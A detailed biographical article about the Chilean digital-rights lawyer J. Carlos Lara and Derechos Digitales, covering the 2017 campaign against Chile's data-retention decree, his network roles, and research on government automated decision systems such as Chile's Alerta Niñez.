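# Juan Carlos Lara: Chilean lawyer and co-executive director of Derechos Digitales

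## Legal training and research work until 2021

Juan Carlos Lara, who usually signs as J. Carlos Lara, is a Chilean lawyer who works on technology and human rights. He has spent most of his career at Derechos Digitales, a Latin American non-profit based in Santiago, and has led it jointly with the Brazilian researcher Jamila Venturini since September 2021. Before that he directed its research and public policy work, on subjects from copyright to police surveillance. Paloma Lara Castro, the Paraguayan lawyer who is the organisation's public policy director, is a different person.

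Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and access to knowledge, as they apply to digital technology. There is no fixed list, but *Derechos digitales en Iberoamérica*, a March 2023 collection by Ávila, Costa and colleagues, groups them around privacy, the ethical use of artificial intelligence, free expression, public participation in digital government and unequal access to the internet. Lara wrote the chapter on free expression, which starts from a 2011 report by the UN's special rapporteur on that right. He interprets the report as treating the internet as a means by which people exercise all their other rights, including economic and social ones, whereas some of the press took it to declare internet access itself a human right. He therefore believes that an attack on the network, its services or its users can also be an attack on free expression, even if nothing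 is deleted, because some measures discourage people from speaking in public. This view helps explain why Lara, a specialist in free expression, spent years working on telephone records.

Derechos Digitales (Spanish for "digital rights") has existed since 2005. It is separate from the Mexican group R3D, whose full name contains the same two words. It does research, runs public campaigns and lobbies officials and companies. Its *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America* lists lawyers, engineers, journalists and sociologists on a team from more than ten countries. The organisation relies largely on grants. Its annual report for 2017 gives a budget of about 423 million Chilean pesos, of which the Ford Foundation supplied 44%, Global Partners 15%, the development research funder IDRC 11% and Google 6%.

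### Education and early posts

Lara has a law degree from the University of Chile and a master's in law and technology from the University of California, Berkeley, according to the author's note in the book by Ávila and colleagues. Neither the note nor the organisation's staff page gives years for the degrees, and the staff page also omits the subject of the master's. The 2015 and 2016 editions of a report he co-wrote list only the Chilean degree, but in an interview some years later he said he had also studied in California. He may have studied at Berkeley between 2016 and the interview, though the report's two-line author's note could simply have left out an earlier degree.

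That interview, Ponce de Leon and Lara (2023) in *Project Galileo Spotlight*, is also Lara's fullest account of the organisation's early years. Francisco Ponce de Leon worked for Cloudflare, an internet company that protects the websites of non-profits free of charge through Project Galileo. Cloudflare's page gives an air date of 24 October 2023, but the recording almost certainly dates from 4 May 2021. In it, Ponce de Leon remarks that the fifth of May "is tomorrow", says the pandemic had lasted a year and a few months, and introduces Lara by the title he held before he became co-director.

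Lara's first known jobs were as a research assistant at the University of Chile's Centre of Studies in Information Law and in private practice, where he advised public and private clients on intellectual property, according to Necessary and Proportionate's *J. Carlos Lara*, an undated profile on a website about surveillance and human rights. Universidad de Chile's *Academics* lists the centre's academic coordinator, Daniel Álvarez, a copyright and privacy specialist, as a founder of Derechos Digitales, Lara's later employer. Lara may have come to the organisation through the centre, but the two biographies do not establish this.

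Lara joined Derechos Digitales in 2008, three years after its founding, which fits his remark to Ponce de Leon that he was not part of the organisation at the beginning. *State Communications Surveillance and the Protection of Fundamental Rights in Chile* (Hernández and Lara, 2015) contains the earliest dated record of his title, listing him in December 2015 as director of research and public policies. The 2016 re:publica conference programme (*J. Carlos Lara*) lists him as "Research & Policy Manager", and the revised edition of the surveillance report from that July (Hernández and Lara, 2016) uses "director" again. These look like two translations of one job, since he coordinated the same team according to the conference profile. He held the post by the end of 2015 and still held it in May 2021. His title during his first seven years there is less clear.

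### From Santiago to the region

In the interview, Lara described the founders as "a bunch of lawyers working in technology law in Santiago". At first they worked only on Chile. He said that roughly seven years before the interview (around 2014), the organisation decided to seek the same influence across Latin America that it thought it had won in Chile. He attributed the decision to its results at home and the contacts these had brought with groups elsewhere, some of which had originally inspired the founders.

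Derechos Digitales made its first hire outside Chile in 2015. By May 2021 it had staff in Brazil, Uruguay, Colombia and El Salvador, and it had previously had people in Venezuela and Mexico. According to its annual report for 2017, that year it ran digital security workshops for women activists in Guatemala and Bolivia, coordinated researchers from six countries on cybercrime law, and took part in a study of net neutrality (the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike) in Chile, Colombia, Brazil and Mexico.

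Lara called Latin America "a tricky region" and said conditions for this kind of work were much better in a few countries than in the rest. At the end of the interview, he chose to talk about a success in Chile.

### The campaign against the "Spy Decree"

It concerned data retention, a legal duty for telecommunications companies to store records of their customers' communications for a set time. Chile already had such a duty under Article 222 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which obliges internet providers to record the IP numbers (the numerical addresses that identify a connection) of their subscribers' connections. Providers must keep these records for at least one year and make them available to prosecutors. *Informe de las partes interesadas* (2019), a submission by Derechos Digitales, Ciudadano Inteligente, Fundación ProAcceso and Privacy International to the UN's periodic review of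 human rights in Chile, points out that the article sets no maximum period.

Decree 866 of 2017 would have doubled the retention period to two years and greatly expanded the records companies had to keep. The submission lists the customer's details, calls made and received, websites visited, voice and data traffic, use of messaging services and the location of every customer. Access Now, an international digital rights group, also listed device information and financial data tied to the telephone account. Companies would not have had to keep the content of conversations, but they would have had two years of records showing where each customer had been and whom they had contacted, whether or not anyone suspected them of a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Chile's Troubling Move Against Privacy* (2017) gave the example of a call to a suicide hotline, from which an official could draw conclusions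 without hearing the conversation.

Human Rights Watch says President Michelle Bachelet signed the decree in June 2017, while Access Now says the interior ministry issued it in August; the two dates may refer to different steps. Derechos Digitales made the text public around the start of September.

Critics worried about how officials might read two other parts of the decree. One clause forbade companies to use technology that could hinder interception. Human Rights Watch warned that a broad reading would amount to a ban on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The decree also required a court order for listening in on calls but did not mention one for access to stored records. Critics took this to mean that police could browse the records without a judge's approval, which may be an overstatement. Rodriguez and Alimonti (2020) explain in *The State of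 Communication Privacy Law in Chile* that the existing rule on stored records does not mention a judge either. The requirement comes from Article 9 of the same code, which demands prior judicial approval for any step that restricts constitutional rights, and a decree could not have repealed it. Still, with so much more data in storage, leaving the requirement unstated was a poor safeguard.

The objection that mattered most in the end was to the use of a decree instead of a law. Chile's constitution allows the state to open or intercept private communications only in cases set out by law, and more generally requires that restrictions on fundamental rights be made by law. Congress passes laws, while the president and ministers issue decrees, which can fill in the details of a law but cannot create new restrictions. Derechos Digitales argued that a change to the Criminal Procedure Code needed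 a vote in Congress. Access Now took up the argument and added that the decree also bypassed the public debate that such a vote would bring. The code's phrase "not less than" one year could be used to defend the decree's two-year storage period, but not its coverage of location histories, messaging records and other kinds of data that the code never mentions.

The government's practical case was about criminal investigations, since police usually learn which records they need only after a crime, and by then a company may have deleted them. A general duty to store data keeps the evidence available, including for crimes that take more than a year to come to light. This is a serious argument, and Human Rights Watch accepted that investigators may reasonably demand specific data, subject to safeguards. The dispute was over storing everyone's data in advance. Access Now cited the Chilean activist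 Paz Peña, who had found no proof that blanket retention helps investigations much more than surveillance of particular suspects. Critics also pointed to the European Union's top court, which had ruled against indiscriminate retention in 2014 and 2016, though its rulings did not bind Chile.

According to Derechos Digitales and its three co-signatories, the government also argued that the records were only metadata (data about a communication, as opposed to its content) and so not personal data. This argument was weaker, because Chile's data protection law covers information about any identified or identifiable person, which seems to include a location history filed under a customer's name.

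Before the decree could take force, the Comptroller General's Office, which checks the legality of the executive's acts, had to approve it in a procedure called *toma de razón*, so opponents could take their case there. Derechos Digitales says it was the first organisation to go formally to the Comptroller, and two other Chilean groups, Instituto Chileno de Derecho y Tecnologías and Fundación Datos Protegidos, also filed documents. Lara told Ponce de Leon that this was "not exactly litigation", though his organisation treated it much like a court case and did its own legal research. At the same time, it campaigned publicly under the hashtag #DecretoEspía (Spy Decree), a name that caught on. By early October Access Now was urging people abroad to join the campaign on Twitter.

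The Comptroller rejected the decree in November 2017. According to Human Rights Watch's *Chile*, the country chapter of its review of that year, the reason was that the power to make such a rule belongs to the legislature, not the executive. The campaign had won completely but on narrow grounds, because the ruling did not decide whether two years of retention would violate the right to privacy. Congress could still try to pass such a rule, and Lara acknowledged that the idea came back as a bill, though he thought it had a much lower chance of success. He also believed the campaign had "changed the conversation" and that any new attempt would meet more resistance. In early 2019, however, his own organisation was warning the UN that a new government's plans for stronger police powers could revive the expansion of data retention.

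The old one-year rule stayed in force. In June 2020, Rodriguez and Alimonti wrote that companies still had to follow it, and that the records could be accessed only with a judge's order and only for crimes that carry at least five years and a day in prison.

It is hard to say how much of the campaign was Lara's own work. He says "we" throughout his account, and the annual report credits the organisation without naming him. The executive director at the time was María Paz Canales. The organisation's 2017 study of data retention carries the name of another researcher, Marianne Díaz. Lara's titles before and after the campaign suggest that the legal research fell within his area, but they do not show who drafted the filing or thought of the hashtag.

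His earliest signed and dated work on surveillance is the 2015 report with Valentina Hernández, produced in alliance with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. His most developed piece on the subject came a year after the fight over the decree. *Propuesta de estándares legales para la vigilancia en Chile* (Canales and Lara, 2018) sets out what a surveillance law should contain. Under their proposal, the law would specify which crimes justify surveillance, which categories of people the police may watch and for how long, how officials may use and share the data, and when they must destroy it. The state would also have to prove that no less intrusive method would work, and could not justify surveillance just because a technology is cheap and available.

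Canales and Lara wanted these limits to bind both the agencies that request surveillance orders and the judges who grant them. The scandal over a police intelligence operation called Huracán had recently shown why the limits should cover judges. In 2017, police arrested eight leaders of Mapuche indigenous communities based on messages supposedly taken from their phones. Prosecutors later closed the case after concluding that a police intelligence unit had tampered with the phones to manufacture evidence. The police had a court order for the operation, but the four groups said in the 2019 submission that the order was far too broad and that the judge had not examined the substance of the request.

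Lara was still directing research when he spoke to Cloudflare in May 2021. By then, part of that research was about automated decision systems in four South American countries. Four months later, he and Venturini took over the organisation.

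## Joint leadership since 2021 and work in international networks

Lara and Venturini, both already managers at Derechos Digitales, became its co-executive directors on 1 September 2021. They succeeded María Paz Canales, a Chilean lawyer who had been executive director since 2017. Canales stayed on as an adviser on global policy, according to Bot Populi's undated author profile, *María Paz Canales*.

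Derechos Digitales' announcement, *The Start of a New Cycle*, said the organisation had grown and needed more capacity at the top to act quickly and effectively. Sharing the directorship does not obviously achieve this, since two directors may have to agree before either can act, and the announcement does not explain how they would divide the work. The directors' main goal was to deepen the organisation's regional work and bring a Latin American perspective to debates on technology policy. Joint leadership suits that goal better, because the two come from different countries and professions. Venturini is a journalist with a master's degree in social sciences from FLACSO Argentina, according to the OECD's *Jamila Rodrigues Venturini*.

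Other organisations sometimes call Lara or Venturini "executive director", as the OECD does with Venturini and the hosts of a 2023 event in Washington did with Lara. This appears to be loose usage, since Derechos Digitales lists both as co-executive directors in its own staff lists. There is no evidence that Lara has ever run the organisation alone.

### The organisation's work in 2025

Wahnish, the organisation's communications officer, wrote the *Anual Report 2025*, and Lara and Venturini signed its opening remarks. Revenue that year was about 1,027 million Chilean pesos, more than twice the 2017 budget, though inflation accounts for part of the increase.

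The directors began their account of the year with WSIS+20, the United Nations review of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005. Derechos Digitales took part through the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS, a civil society alliance. The final text met two of the coalition's goals. It kept the "multi-stakeholder" model of internet governance, in which companies, technical experts and civil society groups take part alongside governments, and it continued the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting where these groups discuss policy.

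These victories largely preserved two existing arrangements, and the directors did not claim that the coalition had won them alone. They acknowledged that the text left out many of the most ambitious proposals, which they did not name. They also noted that there was still no binding mechanism to make states carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation.

Lara's own part in the negotiations is unclear. Paloma Lara Castro was the organisation's panellist when it ran a session in Geneva in July 2025 on the obstacles facing civil society groups from poorer countries, according to ITU's *Defending Our Voice* (2025).

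The directors also reported two successes at the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In Argentina, Meta had removed a poem critical of the government. Derechos Digitales and another group, Conectando Derechos, asked the Board to reverse the removal, and it did. In Peru, the Board ordered Meta to take down a post in which an extremist religious group incited violence against an activist.

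The organisation therefore wanted Meta to restore speech in one case and remove it in the other. This is consistent with the broad view of free expression in Lara's 2023 chapter, since threats can also silence people. The directors said the Board took their submission into account in the Argentine case, but said only that the Board ruled in their favour in the Peruvian one. The annual report credits the organisation with this work and does not say whether Lara drafted any of it.

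### Network memberships and Lara's own seats

Derechos Digitales belongs to more than 20 networks. In some of them, members mostly do research and advocacy together. In 2025, Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American organisations, published a study of surveillance in seven countries, from Mexico to Chile. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) is an international network of groups that work on technology and social justice. In a joint interview with APC in April 2025, Lara and Venturini said that Derechos Digitales and APC had submitted reports on Chile, Brazil and Ecuador to the UN's periodic human rights reviews and had worked together on the Global Digital Compact.

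Unlike these networks, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) also has technology companies as members, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Derechos Digitales joined in 2017 (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Organizations from the Middle East and Latin America*, 2017). GNI's principles on free expression and privacy are meant to guide companies when governments demand users' data or the removal of content. Independent experts periodically assess how well the companies follow them.

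According to the Global Network Initiative's membership brochure, *Folleto de membresía* (2025), civil society members must adopt the same principles, take part in meetings and working groups, and keep internal discussions confidential. In return, they get direct access to the companies and a chance to influence their policies. The confidentiality rule could constrain an organisation that campaigns in public, because it may learn things about a company that it cannot publish. In the APC interview, both directors also called for laws that would make the largest technology companies put human rights and democracy above commercial interests. An organisation can press for such laws while using voluntary channels like GNI, but membership means holding private talks with companies it criticises publicly.

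The Global Network Initiative's (GNI) *Board of Directors* lists Lara as an alternate member for civil society. *GNI Welcomes Rafael Zanatta to its Board of Directors* (2025) describes Zanatta, a Brazilian researcher who took up the same kind of seat that year, as an elected but "non-voting" representative. Lara's seat presumably works the same way, giving him a place in discussions of GNI's strategy but no vote on it.

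His other seat is on the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. The network has up to 30 members from outside government. They can raise issues on their own initiative or comment on draft statements when governments ask, but the governments decide what to adopt.

Lara was a member of the Freedom Online Coalition's advisory network by March 2023, and Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, names him among the members for 2026 to 2028. It is harder here to separate his role from his organisation's. Derechos Digitales counts the network among its own memberships, and the coalition's *Advisory Network* lists Lara under the organisation's name while marking some others as serving in an "individual capacity". But Derechos Digitales could not simply pass his seat to a colleague, because under the coalition's *FOC Advisory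 Network (FOC-AN) Selection Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), membership is not transferable and a seat becomes vacant if its holder's affiliation changes.

### Lara's criticism of the coalition's governments

Lara's most detailed public comments on the coalition come from a panel in Washington in March 2023, when the United States had just taken over as chair. In DFRLab's transcript, *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities as it takes the helm* (2023), he called the coalition "a work in progress". He thought its principles were useful but wanted member governments, including Chile's, to follow them at home.

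His strongest example was spyware, software that secretly collects information from a person's device. President Biden had issued an order that day limiting US agencies' use of commercial spyware. Lara welcomed it as a first step and hoped other countries would go further by banning any surveillance technology that poses grave risks to human rights, whether or not a company sells it. He then said he could think of a couple of Latin American countries that were regular customers of spyware companies, and that one of them belonged to the coalition. He did not name it, so the charge can't be checked from his remarks alone. If he was right, a member government was buying the kind of tool that the coalition was about to address in a new set of principles.

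Asked about the lack of privacy legislation, he said that rules also need institutions, money and trained officials to enforce them. The United States, which led the coalition when he spoke, withdrew by letter in February 2026, leaving 41 members, according to Media Rights Agenda.

Lara also argued on the panel that the usual idea of an internet shutdown is too narrow for Latin America. He described a South American country whose government had left people without service because it neglected the cable and "let it rot" rather than cutting it. Elsewhere, authorities block a single platform or cut service in one area, then blame heavy demand or a company's technical failure. A government can therefore deny a shutdown even when people can't use the internet.

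This is a good reason to track more than nationwide blackouts. But a drawback of the wider definition is that it groups neglect with deliberate blocking, and the two need different remedies. A court can overturn an order to block a service, whereas a decaying network needs investment, and it may be hard to prove that anyone intended the decay.

### The 2025 essay on the right to connect

Lara returned to these problems in the opening chapter of Venturini, Lara and colleagues' *Latin America in a Glimpse*, which Derechos Digitales published for its twentieth anniversary. In the chapter, which he alone signed, he argues that getting people online has always been a political struggle as well as a technical task, because whoever controls the connection has power over those who depend on it.

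The main legal success in Lara's account is Chile's Law 20.453 of 2010, which he describes as the first in the world to establish net neutrality. It bars providers from arbitrarily blocking or slowing content and requires them to disclose the terms of their service plans. He credits organised social movements with pushing for the law.

But he concedes that the principle has been hard to put into practice. Mobile companies offer plans in which certain services do not count towards the data allowance. Lara considers this an infringement of net neutrality, because customers with little money will tend to stay within the free services. Defenders of such plans usually argue that limited access is better than none for people who cannot afford more. His objection is strongest where the free services become, in effect, the whole internet for poorer users.

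Lara links the cost problem to concentrated ownership. A few operators dominate telecommunications in almost every Latin American country. This raises concerns about high prices and poor service, and makes it harder for alternative projects to attract private investment. He wants governments to intervene to encourage competition, though he admits that in some countries this may not be a priority or even legally possible.

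His main example of an alternative is community networks, which local people build and run themselves, often with cheap equipment and free software. Indigenous communities in Mexico, for instance, put up antennas to create mobile networks where commercial operators provided no service. Few countries have clear rules for such projects, so many pioneers worked in legal uncertainty. Lara wants funding and training for local leaders, and easier access to the radio frequencies that wireless networks need.

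The essay also covers people who lose a connection they already have. In December 2015, a Brazilian judge ordered a temporary nationwide block on WhatsApp over a dispute between the criminal courts and the company. The block affected about 100 million users in Brazil, and others in Uruguay, Chile and Venezuela because those countries shared network infrastructure with Brazil. In 2019, large Brazilian providers blocked the website of Women on Waves, which offers information about safe abortion. Lara cites findings by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, that the providers acted without a clear court order. A company's decision to block may be harder to challenge than a court order if users never learn of it.

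Lara concludes that Latin America has been a "global laboratory" for rights related to connectivity and can offer lessons to the rest of the world. He points to Chile's law, early debates about making internet access a constitutional right, and discussions of participatory internet governance. These examples show that the region was early to legislate and debate, but not that its laws worked. Lara himself says that tens of millions of people still lack a reliable or affordable connection. Derechos Digitales' June 2025 column *The challenge of building the future of human rights* adds that many people can get online only by mobile phone, on restrictive plans that violate net neutrality. Lara's essay does not compare Chile with countries that had no such law, so a government considering a similar one could not tell from the essay whether Chile's law reduced blocking or improved service.

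The community networks are better evidence because they provided service where there had been none, although Lara does not say how many people they reach or how long they last. Some of the most useful lessons may come from the failures he describes, such as the WhatsApp case, which is a warning to any country that shares infrastructure with its neighbours. His claim is convincing if it means that others can learn from Latin America's experience, but he has not shown that they should adopt its laws.

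### Representation where decisions are made

Lara and Venturini believe the rest of the world often overlooks what Latin America has to offer. In their joint answers to APC, they objected to the common description of the region as a consumer of technology rather than a producer. They said its civil society was a leader in analysing the effects of artificial intelligence and "data colonialism", the idea that powerful companies and countries extract data from poorer ones much as colonial powers extracted resources. But they said representation in international decision-making forums "remains unequal" because of barriers to participation and because states and companies vary in their willingness to address the region's concerns.

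They gave no figures, but the description of their organisation's Geneva session lists some of the barriers: visa and travel problems, a lack of transparency and little influence over the agenda. Lack of money is another barrier. The directors told APC that many Latin American initiatives struggle to keep going, and demand for the organisation's own grants supports this. In 2025, its Digital Rights Fund received 118 applications and supported nine recipients, while its emergency fund received 77 and supported 16.

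The bodies on which Lara sits only partly support the directors' complaint. Five of the Freedom Online Coalition's 41 member governments are Latin American, and the selection rules for its advisory network reserve at least three seats for Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with four each for Africa and Asia-Pacific. At GNI, two of the three civil society alternates, Lara and Zanatta, come from Latin American organisations. The complaint is therefore more persuasive about a lack of power than a lack of representation, since the advisory network can only advise and GNI's alternates do not vote.

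## How he came to work on artificial intelligence

Lara came to artificial intelligence (AI) through privacy law and governments' use of personal data. In 2014 he and two colleagues, Pincheira and Vera, wrote a study of privacy in Chilean law. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021) quotes their observation that Chilean courts had developed the right to privacy mainly around private communications and the home. That approach is better suited to cases like telephone tapping than to cases where a ministry combines its own databases to make predictions about people.

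Chile had already regulated one such prediction in business. A credit information company then known as Dicom gave people a risk score that depended partly on how often others had asked about them, so someone who compared loans at several banks could look riskier without owing anything. A 2011 law banned commercial risk scores based on anything other than objective information about late or failed payments. Valderrama asks whether scores produced outside commerce need similar limits.

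Derechos Digitales took up that kind of question in 2019, when it began a research programme called "Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion in Latin America", funded by IDRC. Lara coordinated the programme with Venturini and the researcher Patricio Velasco but did not write its main reports. In 2020 he published, as sole author, a chapter on human rights and ethical frameworks for AI under his full surname, Lara Gálvez. Valderrama cites the chapter in support of minimum rules that go beyond voluntary guidelines.

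### Four systems, one method

The programme studied one government system in each of four countries. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini (2021) explain in *Decisiones automatizadas en la función pública en América Latina* that they wanted systems central to a public policy, in varied fields such as employment, social assistance, justice and health. Researchers living in each country used a common template to describe the population and its internet access, the relevant law, the data used, how officials decided to adopt the system, and its technical design, including any audits or ways to challenge a result.

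They did this work in the second half of 2020. Because of the pandemic, they relied mostly on public documents, press reports and freedom of information requests, and did some interviews remotely.

In his May 2021 conversation with Ponce de Leon, Lara said the programme covered tools sold as AI "regardless of whether they are actually artificial intelligence or not". The broad scope made sense because even a simple scoring rule can decide who gets help from the state. But it also means the four cases show more about how governments use data than about AI in particular.

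### Chile's child alert system

Alerta Niñez (Child Alert) was meant to identify children at risk of having their rights violated, so that the state could help before any harm occurred. Sebastián Piñera proposed it in his programme for the 2018–2022 presidential term. In September 2018 the social development ministry opened a tender worth 159 million pesos, about US$231,000. Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private Chilean university, submitted the only bid jointly with the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The project's leader, Rhema Vaithianathan, had already managed the development of a child welfare scoring tool for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania.

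The developers used records of about 3.9 million children aged 15 or younger in June 2016. They assembled 280 variables for each child. The largest group, 75, came from SENAME, the national service that dealt with child protection and young offenders. Another 57 described schooling, 39 came from a public programme for early childhood, 32 from the register of households that seek state benefits, and 16 from the civil registry. The remaining 61 described crime and social conditions near the child's home.

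The developers could not directly measure violations of a child's rights, so they used contact with SENAME during the following two years as a substitute. They concentrated on children whom the authorities separated from their families, because the model predicted that outcome best. They used LASSO regression, which gives each variable a weight and reduces the weights of uninformative variables to zero. They trained the model on two-thirds of the records and tested it on the rest.

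The result was a risk score for each child. The ministry turned the scores into a ranked list for each of the 12 municipal children's offices in the pilot. Each office's coordinator distributed the cases to case managers, who had to try three times to contact each family within ten working days. Families could refuse. If they accepted, the manager visited the home, completed a standard assessment and drew up a plan of up to four months to connect the family with services.

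The test results looked good at first. The LASSO models scored between 0.88 and 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Between 40% and 78% of the children later separated from their families had been ranked in the riskiest 5%, depending on the model and age group.

These numbers do not include false positives, for which the developers gave no rate. Valderrama expected many families on the list to need no help. A 5% cut-off would select about 210,000 of Chile's roughly 4.2 million children and adolescents, but Valderrama could not find out whether the ministry had chosen 5% or 10%.

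The tests may also overstate how well the system performed for the children the municipal offices served. Its best results relied on data about past contact with SENAME, but the offices excluded children who were already in SENAME's network. Without the SENAME variables, the single model for all ages identified between 40% and 63% of later separations, compared with 69% to 78% with them.

Valderrama's most urgent concern was bias by income. Poorer families have more contact with public services and so leave more records. The developers found that the model was better at identifying at-risk children from poorer homes than from richer ones. They considered this less worrying than bias in a parole decision, for example, because a high score led to an offer of help instead of a punishment. But if the help is valuable, at-risk children in richer homes are more likely to miss it, and if families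 experience the contact as an accusation, the burden falls mainly on the poor.

He also warned of a feedback loop, in which high scores could bring more case managers to poor neighbourhoods, where they would then raise more alerts. This was mainly a future risk, since he reports that the model did not yet use alerts from local staff.

The problem with consent is clearer. Families who joined the programme could be asked to sign a form allowing the ministry to use data needed for "the targeting of services". The form did not mention predictive scores, and families saw it only after the system had scored their child. The ministry had legal authority to design tools for targeting social programmes, but Valderrama doubted that "targeting" adequately described predicting a child's future.

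### How officials defended it

Undersecretaries Alejandra Candia and Carol Bown wrote in the press that they had taken every precaution to process the information safely, ethically and transparently. Officials also stressed that participation was voluntary and that people, not software, made the decisions. Ministry documents described the system as support for the information local offices gathered themselves.

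The last defence is partly right. Coordinators did not have to follow the ranking, and local staff could add cases. But the predictive tool was the main way children entered the service. It had identified 56.8% of the children receiving help in November 2020, compared with 32% for the early childhood programme's alerts and 11.2% for local specialists.

When Valderrama asked for more information, officials replied that it was difficult to give details of a tool still in its pilot phase. They refused interviews and withheld the breakdown of flagged children by age, sex and income, saying it might identify individuals. That concern is reasonable for small groups in small municipalities, but it does not explain why the ministry could not publish the model's error rates. Officials said that Eticas, a Spanish consultancy, would audit the algorithm for bias with funding from the Inter-American Development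 Bank, but Valderrama found no results from the audit.

By August 2020 the pilot municipalities were serving 3,354 children. Nobody outside the ministry could tell whether staff had used the scores to find children they would otherwise have missed, or whether any family had suffered from an unwanted visit. Valderrama thought the attempt could be worthwhile if the ministry first published full documentation, let people contest their results and opened the system to public audit, and he did not call for its abolition.

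### Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay

In Brazil, the economy ministry and Microsoft agreed to add AI to SINE, the national employment system. The software would build profiles of unemployed workers and suggest suitable jobs and training. Brazil had a workforce of more than 86 million, but about 47 million people had no internet access, so many job seekers might not have been able to use it. The government paid Microsoft nothing. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini suspected that Microsoft's real benefit was the data, because official documents mentioned a possible link to a statistical tool owned by its subsidiary LinkedIn. The final agreement did not mention the link, so the suspicion remains unproven.

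PretorIA was a tool for Colombia's Constitutional Court, which selects cases for review from *tutelas*, petitions to protect fundamental rights. The number of tutelas rose from 370,000 in 2009 to 620,000 in 2019. The software labels rulings by categories people defined in advance and produces summary sheets, which help the court find recurring issues. It built on Prometea, an earlier Argentine system. Lara told Cloudflare that the tools in all four countries affected fundamental rights, including access to justice. His colleagues wrote more cautiously that the available information did not suggest that PretorIA affected individual rights.

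Uruguay's health ministry launched the Coronavirus UY app in March 2020. Users could report symptoms and consult health workers remotely. From June, the app could also use Bluetooth technology from Google and Apple to alert users who had been in contact with an infected person. Private companies developed it for free, without a public call for bids. Uruguay had the most favourable conditions of the four countries, with universal health cover and a data protection law that the European Commission had recognised as adequate. The app is the weakest example of an automated decision system, because it mainly informed people and connected them with care.

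Private organisations, including universities, helped design all four systems, and most of the projects began as offers from outside government. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini point out that private funding can keep a project away from the legislature, which normally approves public spending. In Chile, however, the ministry paid for the system through a tender.

### The lesson Lara drew

Lara said the research was about a broader issue of public policy than "whether we program the algorithm in this or that way". He said the issue also included who takes part in decisions, who monitors a system and whether it is fit for its purpose. He wanted to take its lessons to officials in the four countries and elsewhere, in a form they could use when they next adopted a technology.

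The Chilean case supports Lara, because better code would not have told families about the scores or given them a say in the system. The government had also planned the tool before it created the offices that would use it. But some of the most important policy choices were made in designing the model. By choosing to predict family separation, the developers narrowed a broad promise to protect children's rights to something a database could measure. Officials who follow Lara's advice would still need someone who can examine the code and the data.

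Case studies are a good way to find out who proposed a system, what it was supposed to do and where practice differs from the official description. They can't show how common such systems are or whether these four are typical, particularly since Lara said the team had picked a few from several known cases, some of them famous. The researchers also didn't compare the systems with what officials would have decided without them, so it's unclear whether a biased score is better or worse than a biased official.

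The researchers also had some connection to Alerta Niñez. Its developers had interviewed Velasco and another member of Derechos Digitales as experts in 2019. Velasco then helped coordinate the programme that published Valderrama's criticism that this consultation was too narrow. The criticism rests largely on the developers' own report, so the connection does not discredit it, but an independent audit would have carried more weight.

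Derechos Digitales has since continued the case studies with researchers from several countries and collected them in *Inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2025). Newer evidence also suggests that secrecy was not limited to Alerta Niñez. Chile's transparency council asked 18 public institutions about automated tools used for benefits and services, including whether they had manuals, outside designers and audits. It found gaps in the information, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

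### The 2024 workshop and report

By 2024 the organisation's work on AI had moved from individual government systems to rules for the technology as a whole. From 21 to 23 August that year, it and four partner groups that study surveillance, data and feminist approaches to AI brought researchers and activists together at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The meeting had seven round tables of about an hour each. Five working groups then discussed data, design and development, methodology, research and public policy in more depth.

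Mendes drafted the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice*, which came out in December 2024. Lara and Venturini had general supervision of the work, and Venturini also edited the report and co-wrote its foreword. Lara was one of four people who checked the text. The English edition calls this task "proofreading", while the Spanish edition, *Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social* (2024), calls it "revisión de textos", which can mean a fuller review. Lara is not credited as an author of any part of the report, so its arguments are not necessarily in his own words.

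The participants wanted common human rights standards for AI across Latin America, with ways to monitor whether companies meet them. They also called for more money for technologies with a social purpose and closer contact with software developers, whose training rarely covers social questions. Paola Ricaurte, a professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, proposed asking whether technology is the best answer to a problem before choosing a system. Her question is close to Lara's about fitness for purpose, but it comes earlier, when a government can still decide not to buy anything.

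One reason for wanting regional standards was that the existing global ones are weak. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has the support of 193 member states but no legal force. Participants heard that Chile had consulted various interested parties, but not civil society, before assessing its readiness to apply the recommendation. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and jurisdictions, had found 33 AI frameworks that dealt with labour issues, only seven of them legally binding.

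Critics of the index thought a single global measure could oversimplify local conditions, and others feared that too much regulation might hold back innovation. The report records these concerns but does not resolve them. The participants came from universities, civil society and international bodies, so the agenda is best read as a set of shared priorities that its supporters still had to negotiate with governments and companies.

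Pedro Vaca, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' special rapporteur for freedom of expression, spoke at the workshop, where participants identified his office's public consultations as an opportunity to influence policy. In March 2026, Derechos Digitales responded to one with evidence on governments' use of AI, including the case studies it had begun in 2019 (Derechos Digitales, 2026).

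## His views on AI and the case against them

In 2025 *El hilo*, a podcast from the Spanish-language audio producer Radio Ambulante, interviewed Lara about the spread of AI in Latin American policing. According to Wahnish, the episode covered predictive policing and facial recognition cameras in Chile and included a call for strong regulation to protect people's digital security. Wahnish's short summary uses "we", so it does not separate Lara's argument from his organisation's. It also does not list the harms Lara named or the rules he asked for.

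Lara's earlier statements give a better idea of the rules he favours. The surveillance law he and Canales proposed in 2018 would require the state to prove that no less intrusive method could work. In Washington in 2023, he wanted governments to ban any surveillance technology that poses grave risks to human rights. He therefore seems to accept some police technology within strict legal limits and to consider other technology too dangerous for limits to help. Those principles alone don't establish whether facial recognition should be limited or banned.

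### How the Chilean systems work

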